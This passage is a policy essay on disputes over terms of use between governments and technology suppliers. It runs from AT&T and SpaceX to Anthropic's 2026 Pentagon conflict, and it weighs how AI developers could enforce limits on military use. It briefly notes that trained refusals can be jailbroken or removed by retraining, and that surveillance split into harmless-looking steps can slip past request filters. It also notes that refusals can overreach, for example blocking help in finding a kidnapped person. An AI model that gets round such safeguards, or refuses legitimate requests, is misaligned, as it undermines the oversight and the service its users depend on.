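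Microsoft kept part of its business with the Israeli defense ministry, including some cloud and AI services. But by May 2026 defense units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, and Microsoft and the ministry expected to renew their contract on a smaller scale. Berger warns that if such cutoffs become common, security agencies may avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones. Israel chose instead to keep using foreign suppliers and restrict their right to refuse service.

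### Twelve disputes compared

| Case | Demand | Replacement time | Who could switch it off | Supplier's dependence on the state | State's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1918–19 | Compensation and its network back | No substitute for its managers | The government, though AT&T's staff ran it | High | Took control and paid generously | AT&T regained its network, with higher rates |
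| AT&T, 1949–56 | To stay whole | Unknown, probably years for missile work | Not at issue | High | Settled the antitrust suit | AT&T kept its factories and laboratories |
| AT&T, 1974–84 | To stay whole | No second national network | AT&T, in theory | High | Pursued the suit despite the Pentagon | AT&T gave up its local companies |
| IBM, 1932–36 | Use of IBM cards only | None for cards, no full substitute for machines | IBM, by taking back machines | Modest | Printed its own cards and sued | The courts struck down the rule |
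| Inmarsat, 1982–91 | Peaceful use only | No other global mobile service | Inmarsat, which its members controlled | Very high | Tolerated naval use | The limit had little effect |
| Space Imaging, 2001 | Payment for exclusive images | No commercial equal | The company, or the state by order | High | Paid $1.9 million a month | The Pentagon got the images |
| Qwest, 2001 | A warrant or other legal authority | No other source for some records | Qwest, which held the records | Significant | Withheld contracts, by an unproven account | Qwest's refusal held |
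| SpaceX in Ukraine, 2022–26 | Limits on place, speed and offensive use | No real alternative by October 2026 | SpaceX | Low toward Ukraine, higher toward Washington | Washington tolerated the limits | Many limits held |
| SpaceX and the Pentagon, 2026 | A higher price for drone connections | No comparable service in time | SpaceX | About a fifth of revenue | Paid | The reported price rose fivefold |
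| Anthropic, 2026 | Bans on two uses | Seven to eight months | The Pentagon | Small in sales, large in exposure to penalties | Replaced and designated it | The Pentagon rejected the bans, and courts split on the penalties |
| Google, 2018 | To leave | Nine months' notice | Unclear | Low | Let the contract lapse | Others did the work |
| Microsoft in Israel, 2025 | No mass surveillance of civilians | Days or weeks, reportedly | Microsoft | Low | Moved the data | The use apparently moved |

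These disputes involve only nine suppliers, all American except Inmarsat. They are also the disputes that became known, often because someone sued or leaked documents. A supplier that drops a condition after a private phone call leaves no public record, and neither does an agency that quietly accepts one. Anthropic's two bans applied to the Pentagon for about two years and drew little notice until the department tried to remove them. Conditions that are quietly accepted may be more common than open disputes, and so may conditions that are quietly dropped. With so few cases, an explanation that fits most of them could still be wrong, so a case that clearly contradicts an explanation is more informative than one that fits it.

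### Being hard to replace

A supplier's indispensability explains the financial outcomes best. AT&T got generous terms in 1918 because nobody else could run the telephones, and SpaceX could raise its price because no rival could connect the drones in time. Anthropic's loss of its Pentagon business also fits this pattern, since other AI companies were ready to replace it.

How hard a supplier is to replace does not explain every outcome. The Justice Department pursued AT&T's breakup over the Pentagon's objections. IBM lost its punch-card rule even though no other company's machines could fully replace its own. Inmarsat had the only global mobile service, yet navies used it in war. Microsoft was easy to replace and still stopped supplying part of a surveillance program.

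A government's dependence gives a supplier leverage only if the supplier might stop supplying it. AT&T was very unlikely to disconnect the country's telephones over an antitrust suit. The government must also depend on the supplier for the thing in dispute. It needed IBM's machines, but the dispute was over punch cards, which it could print itself.

### Being able to switch the technology off

Technical control explains much of the difference between Starlink, which SpaceX could cut off in the middle of a battle, and Claude, which Anthropic could not. Microsoft, like SpaceX, could disable services without its customer's help.

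Keeping control of the technology did not always let a supplier enforce its conditions. Inmarsat operated its own network but answered to the member countries whose navies were using it, so its limit on military use had little effect. IBM had the right to take back its machines, but this did not keep its rule that customers use only IBM cards in force.

Two clauses in Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon probably had some force even without technical control to back them up. Officials could have kept the contract and ignored the clauses, which Anthropic had no means of enforcing, but they spent three months trying to change them. Government lawyers and contractors may have been unwilling to break written terms.

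### What the condition costs the state

The government often accepts conditions that place little burden on it. The Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's contractual limits, which largely followed existing law. SpaceX's limits in Ukraine placed little burden on Washington because Ukrainian soldiers suffered most of the harm.

Anthropic's case fits the explanation less well. No public evidence shows that its bans had ruined an operation in two years, yet they provoked the harshest response of the twelve cases. Fear of setting a precedent is a plausible reason, but the explanation can't be tested if any harsh response counts as proof of serious hidden harm.

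OpenAI's agreement suggests that officials cared more about who had the authority to set limits than about interrupted service. If interruptions had been their main concern, OpenAI's control of its safety software should have worried them more than Anthropic's written bans.

Giving a supplier what it wants can also be harder for one part of the government than for another. Keeping AT&T intact suited the Pentagon in both antitrust cases, but it suited the Justice Department's leaders only in the first.

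### What the supplier stands to lose

A government's power to penalize a supplier helps explain what the supplier asks for. AT&T depended on regulators and antitrust officials, and it asked to keep its corporate structure. SpaceX limited what Ukraine could do with Starlink but mainly sought money from Washington, which licenses its launches and buys its services. Israel could stop buying from Microsoft, but it lacked the US government's power over the company.

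Exposure to penalties makes refusal less likely but does not rule it out. Anthropic had a great deal to lose and still refused. It believed in its limits, and some customers rewarded it for keeping them. Qwest also turned down the NSA while seeking classified government work.

SpaceX in Ukraine and Microsoft in Israel both had technical control over their services and were relatively safe from punishment. Both cut off a foreign military customer, and their own government did not publicly force them to restore the service. But only SpaceX is known to have stopped an operation, because Ukrainian units had no other network. A supplier with control and relative safety from punishment can prevent its product from being used for a particular purpose, but it can stop the activity itself only if the customer has no good substitute.

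### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

A supplier's bargaining position can change after it has built what the state needs. The economist Raymond Vernon described this "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies and the countries where they invest. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out its logic.

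Before a mining company invests, it can choose among several countries, and it has skills that they lack, so a government offers it good terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move the mine. Local people also learn the business, and domestic firms may become able to replace the company. The government can then raise taxes, add conditions or seize the mine.

Even in mining, companies could sometimes protect themselves. When Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott received nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside and outside the country. Anaconda, another American company, had no domestic allies and received nothing.

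The theory was less accurate in manufacturing. Studies reviewed by Eden and colleagues found that companies with advanced technology often kept their bargaining power, because their knowledge was hard to copy and the host country wanted the next product too. In Mexico, the government was strongest before foreign carmakers arrived. The carmakers then gained power as local suppliers and dealers came to depend on them.

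Eden and colleagues propose replacing Vernon's model with one of repeated political bargains, in which either side can gain power and their goals need not conflict. Their model fits more cases but no longer predicts which way power will shift. Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula (2023), in *Integrating host‑country political heterogeneity into MNE–state bargaining*, argue that researchers studying these bargains have paid too little attention to political differences between host countries. AT&T's history suggests that politics within one country matters too, because the company got very different results from different attorneys general.

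American suppliers dealing with Washington are not foreign investors, so Vernon's theory applies to them only by analogy. It fits United Launch Alliance fairly well, since the government eventually helped a rival enter the company's market. It fits Anthropic in part, because the Pentagon asked for broader terms after the company had invested in government work. But Anthropic's most valuable assets were not tied to the government as a mine is tied to its host country, because it could sell its models to other customers. The government's most serious threat was to its business with those customers.

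SpaceX is an exception. Its position has grown stronger even though it could not recover its investment in thousands of satellites by leaving. In 2022 it publicly withdrew its demand that the Pentagon pay for Ukraine's satellite service. By 2026 the Pentagon had reportedly accepted a fivefold price increase for service to its own drones.

SpaceX resembles the carmakers in Mexico more than a mining company in Chile. Its customers built drones and military networks around its service, which made leaving more expensive for them each year. It also kept launching satellites and developing services that the government wanted. Unlike a mine, its satellites can serve customers worldwide, so Washington is not its only important buyer.

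SpaceX also benefited from its rivals' failures. Vernon expected competitors to emerge as others learned the business, and the government has funded two rival rocket makers, but in late November 2026 neither could fly a national security mission. SpaceX's advantage in launches could shrink once their rockets are certified and flying regularly. Its position in satellite communications looks more secure, since its nearest rival has a far smaller network.

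## What this implies for frontier AI developers

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic in 2026 because other companies had models of similar quality and accepted the Pentagon's terms. SpaceX had no comparable rival in satellite communications. An AI developer that wants the government to abide by its conditions needs either a lead like SpaceX's or another way to enforce them.

### How close the leaders are

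No developer had a clear lead in general ability in late 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in early November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither met Epoch's standard for an employee, so a government that lost access to both could still use its own staff for some work.

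Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 in October, three points below that month's leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 an 8-point gap corresponded to about four months. At that rate, Google was roughly six weeks behind.

The ranking of models also changes with the task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's model a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on a test of professional work but found it weak at software engineering. A customer with varied tasks therefore has a reason to keep several suppliers even when nobody is threatening to leave.

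### Models that anyone can download

A government could avoid a developer's conditions by running an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy or see what users do with it. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding the weights "commands the capability on its own terms." He also argues that open models have already caught up with the best closed ones, but the measurements do not support this claim.

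Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the leading open models and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached them. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the UK's AI Security Institute made similar comparisons for hacking. The Institute's estimate appears in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

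| Ability measured | Date | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| General, any country (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General, US models only (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| General (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Semafor) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The second row matters most to the Pentagon, which is very unlikely to build targeting software on a Chinese model. The best open model in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, came out only on December 1. The true lags may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an undated comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret. Raschka points out that closed developers may also have better models they have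 not released.

In hacking, the gap of months corresponds to a large practical difference. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American test of an earlier Kimi model, K3. Given 41 recent flaws in a browser component, K3 never ran code of its choosing, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison is more relevant to a government that can negotiate such access than to an ordinary customer.

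A model six months out of date would also fall short of the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which required the adoption of frontier models within 30 days of release, according to War on the Rocks. Still, an open-weight model gives the government a fallback that no supplier can withdraw. A developer therefore has leverage to set conditions only if its restricted service is better than an unrestricted model from six months earlier.

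### Leaving one supplier for another

The leading models were weeks apart in capability, yet the Pentagon took seven to eight months to replace Claude. Most of the delay came from the software and working habits built around the model. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) doubted in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the military had found an adequate substitute, and wrote that it was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But the news reports they cite for that struggle date from March, and the Pentagon has since declared the changeover finished.

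Palantir, the contractor that owns the Maven targeting system, is probably harder for the Pentagon to replace than any of the developers whose language models run inside its software. Taxpayers paid for Maven's development, but Palantir licenses it back to the armed forces. The system holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, along with the AI tools that turn the data into recommendations. The Pentagon can exchange one language model inside Maven for another and keep the rest, but to replace Palantir it would have to move the data and rebuild the tools.

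The Pentagon is also making it easier to change models. On August 31 it added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Staff who use all three will find it less disruptive to lose one.

### A lead in a single field

A developer may be very hard to replace for one kind of task yet have close rivals in general ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small company network. Ho (2026) concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was less clear.

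That lead was measured against the trend, and the lead over the nearest rival was smaller. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 162 on Epoch's hacking index, against 165 for Mythos Preview. By October, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first at 171, though Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The institute had not yet tested other companies' latest models on it, so the result does not show that OpenAI leads.

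The government's interest in Mythos, weeks after the president had ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, shows that such a lead has some value. Suppose Anthropic had refused to supply Mythos until the Pentagon accepted its bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Officials who expected a rival model within six months would probably have waited, accepting half a year of weaker cyber defenses rather than a lasting limit on military operations. The demand would also have looked like the hold-up the government accused Anthropic of.

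Foreign governments have fewer alternatives than Washington does. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI. When Washington restricted Anthropic's exports in June, government users in allied countries lost access with no contractual remedy. A developer's conditions might therefore hold better against an ally than against Washington, much as SpaceX's did in Ukraine, provided Washington did not object.

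### If AI does the research

A developer's lead could grow if AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. The developer with the best research model could keep it private and use it to build a better one, while rivals worked with weaker tools. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that models that can automate research could produce rapid advances simply by running, without another huge training run. His concern is whether governments could still restrain AI, but the same process could affect competition between developers.

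Faster progress would increase a leader's leverage even if its rivals stayed the same number of months behind. If the leader is three months ahead of a rival and both gain 2 index points a month, the gap is 6 points. If automated research triples the pace for both, the same three-month lead becomes 18 points, which used to take nine months to gain. A government that needed seven months to change suppliers would then give up much more capability during the switch.

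There are also reasons to expect rivals to keep up with the leader. They can automate their own research, hire the leader's staff and train their models on the answers its models give. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, which makes last year's frontier cheaper to reach. Such a wide range shows that the process is poorly understood. As of November, two companies shared the top of the public rankings, which gave no sign of a widening lead. But one company could be further ahead with unreleased models without outsiders knowing.

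### Written terms

A developer with close rivals can still try to make its conditions enforceable. The easiest way is to write them into the contract and withdraw if officials break them, though it may lose business to a supplier with fewer conditions. In 2026 the Pentagon responded to such conditions by demanding that developers allow "all lawful uses," and three of Anthropic's rivals agreed.

Better contract drafting could help a developer whose limits the government accepts. The contract should define the prohibited use rather than rely on Pentagon policy, which can change. Breaches are harder to detect once the company has handed over the model, but an inspector with a security clearance who answers to both sides could check usage records without revealing military operations to the company. An agreed period of continued service after a dispute would also ease fears of a sudden cutoff,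 though the developer would lose the leverage it gets from delay.

### Keeping the model on the developer's servers

A developer that runs the model itself can block a prohibited request as it arrives. This power is the nearest equivalent to SpaceX's control over Starlink, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon relies on it. The developer can also decide which customers can use which of the model's capabilities. For example, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

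This control is expensive because the developer needs secure facilities and cleared staff to screen classified requests. The developer also cannot serve a submarine or drone that has lost its connection. Screening makes the company partly responsible for what it lets through. A filter can check the text of a request but often not its purpose, so it may block a legitimate analysis of a foreign network or allow domestic surveillance split into harmless-looking steps.

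A government that fears a model will be blocked in the middle of an operation will ask to hold the weights on its own machines, or for a contractual right to adjust the filters, a term Google accepted. It can also keep an open-weight model ready as a backup. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries run models on infrastructure they control and negotiate guarantees of access, and the same advice would suit a military.

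### Refusals trained into the model

Training a model to refuse certain tasks builds the limit into the product, so it applies even when the model runs offline and no one at the company is monitoring its use. But the model usually cannot verify who is asking or why. A model trained to refuse surveillance of Americans may also refuse to help find a kidnapped American, and determined users can often jailbreak it. A government with access to the weights may be able to remove the refusals through further training.

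Trained refusals also carry a legal risk that is lower with contract terms. In its September ruling, the appeals court accepted that a developer's influence over each new version of its model could count as "manipulation" under the supply-chain law. A developer that relies on refusals would benefit from publishing what the model refuses and letting the customer test the model before installation. Publication would not satisfy an official who rejects the limit, but it would make a charge of hidden sabotage harder to sustain.

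### Software that treats models as interchangeable

The most developed public proposal for the government's side is *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. It describes several ways in which a supplier can gain influence over military decisions without any authority to command:

- It can build its own restrictions into the model or the terms of service.
- It can change the model's behavior through updates.
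- It can threaten to suspend or reprice the service.
- It can keep information that the customer would need to reconstruct why a model refused.

The paper adds a slower process, in which staff come to treat the model's limits as normal. None of this requires bad intentions.

The remedy is a state-owned layer of software between the models and their users. When an analyst asks for a summary of ship movements, this software records where the data came from and sends the question to one or more models. It converts their answers into a common format, so that later steps don't depend on one company's product. It then applies the military's own rules on how the answer may be used, and passes the result to a person who can accept or reject it. It also logs which model and version answered. If one model refuses or goes offline, the software tries another or switches to a simpler backup.

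Under this design, a refusal by one supplier causes a brief delay. The paper proposes judging any military AI system by whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. Claude's position on classified networks in early 2026 would have failed that test.

The proposal is conceptual. The paper reports no experiment and does not disclose the details, which belong to a proprietary design. The military would have to test every model for every important task, and a backup would help little if it were far worse than the best model. The state can keep using an old version of a model to avoid unwanted changes, but that conflicts with its wish to adopt new ones within 30 days. The state must also own the connecting software itself. If Palantir owns it, as it owns Maven, the Pentagon will depend on an integrator instead of a model developer.

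### Conditions shared by several developers

Interchangeable models do not help a government if all their makers refuse the same use. In the worked example at the start, the rival would no longer offer an unrestricted service, so the government would have to accept the condition or use something worse. Such a shared refusal is fragile, because a single company that agrees to the use can take the whole contract. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms before Anthropic's deadline in February 2026.

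Competitors that agree to refuse a use of their technology can violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Each company may still decide for itself to refuse a use, and may publish its decision.

Good motives offer limited protection under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a rule against competitive bidding, rejecting the engineers' argument that price competition would endanger public safety. *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) is closer to the AI case. Lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had jointly stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, and the Court held the boycott illegal. AI developers who jointly insisted on a ban on mass surveillance would also be competitors withholding a service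 from a government customer to change its terms. They could argue that the ban would not raise their prices, but their lawyers would probably advise against testing that distinction.

Even public statements can lead to a lawsuit. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Similar public opinions are weak evidence of an agreement, and the case does not concern military use. Still, the suit gives developers a reason to avoid discussing common limits.

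Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption for limits on military use looks especially unlikely, because the companies would need it from the government they wanted to restrict.

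### Limits written into law

Courts generally allow competitors to lobby the government together, so developers could jointly ask Congress to enact the limits they cannot agree on privately. A statute prohibiting a particular use would bind the Pentagon whichever model it chose, including an open-weight one. It would also make an "all lawful uses" term more favorable to developers, because the term would no longer cover the prohibited use.

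The developers would lose control over what the limit was. Congress might pass a weaker one, or require suppliers to serve the military without conditions of their own. The president could veto the bill, and if it became law, government lawyers could interpret it narrowly for classified programs that outsiders rarely see.

The legislation pending in October was more modest. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would direct the secretary of defense to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Those measures would give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers without prohibiting any military use. Congress could also use the next renewal of the Defense Production Act to specify whether the president may override a supplier's limits on use.

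### Who should decide

Emil Michael and the America First Policy Institute want elected officials, who answer to voters, to set the rules for military AI, without suppliers adding limits of their own. Toh and Mullins quote Michael as arguing that the military's rules cannot rest "in the hands of one private company." Thayer argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage, and objects to "profit-seeking corporations" defining the terms of war. On this view, an officer who follows the law and a lawful order should not have to consider whether a company in San Francisco disagrees.

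This argument is weakest when officials act in secret, because voters cannot judge a surveillance program they have never heard of. Existing law also may not cover the surveillance that AI has made practical, as Anthropic argued.

Anthropic and the groups that supported it in court defend a supplier's freedom to refuse, which leaves the government free to buy from someone else. That freedom matters because a company's employees have consciences. A government that can ruin a supplier for an honest refusal will also hear less about failures in the products it buys, because other suppliers will keep quiet.

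A supplier's freedom to refuse is easiest to defend when the government has other suppliers, which is also when a refusal has the least effect. Anthropic's two bans did little lasting harm to the country's military ability because rivals stepped in. If Anthropic had been the only possible supplier for years, the same two clauses would have determined national policy on surveillance and weapons, and Thayer's objection would have been much stronger.

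A third group looks to democratic institutions beyond the Pentagon's leadership. Tillipman and Rozenshtein prefer Congress, whose members would have to defend the rules in public. But Congress is slow, and a rule it writes for one generation of models may fit the next badly.

Toh and Mullins add that laws alone cannot give the government control over technology it rents and does not understand. They trace the problem to the late 1970s, when Washington began to outsource weapons development and shed its own expertise. Competition was supposed to lower costs, but the industry consolidated into a handful of firms. They want the government to rebuild its capacity to develop, maintain and oversee parts of its AI infrastructure, starting with the data, while still buying commercial products where that makes sense. They accept that this would be inefficient and expensive at first. It would also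 take years, and the government would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

These positions overlap more than the court battle suggests. Both sides accept that a company may decline the government's business and that the Pentagon may choose another vendor. They disagree mainly about cases where the military already relies on a supplier's product. A contract could deal with much of that disagreement by setting limits on use and terms of exit before anyone builds on the product. Congress would still have to decide which uses no supplier should support.

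### The power of an irreplaceable developer

Even people who support a developer's conditions have reason not to want it to become irreplaceable, because it could then set conditions they dislike. It could charge what it wanted, favor one branch of government over another or drop the original limits. Google renounced AI work on weapons in 2018 and signed a classified military agreement in 2026, so a company's present values are a poor guarantee of its future ones. The public cannot vote out a developer's leaders, though customers and shareholders can put some pressure on them.

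The government might also hesitate to regulate a company it depended on. In 1953 the Pentagon cited its reliance on AT&T to argue for a lenient antitrust settlement, in a letter that AT&T had written. An AI developer in that position could ask for similar leniency on safety testing or on limits to its research. Barnett includes the influence of AI companies among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, though he considers that influence reversible, unlike the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

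Military AI suppliers are already investing in political influence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) examined nine of them and found that the companies and their employees raised their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who oversee the Pentagon by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024. That makes Congress a less neutral judge between the military and its suppliers. It also strengthens the case for paying to keep several suppliers in business, even for people who think Anthropic's two limits were right.
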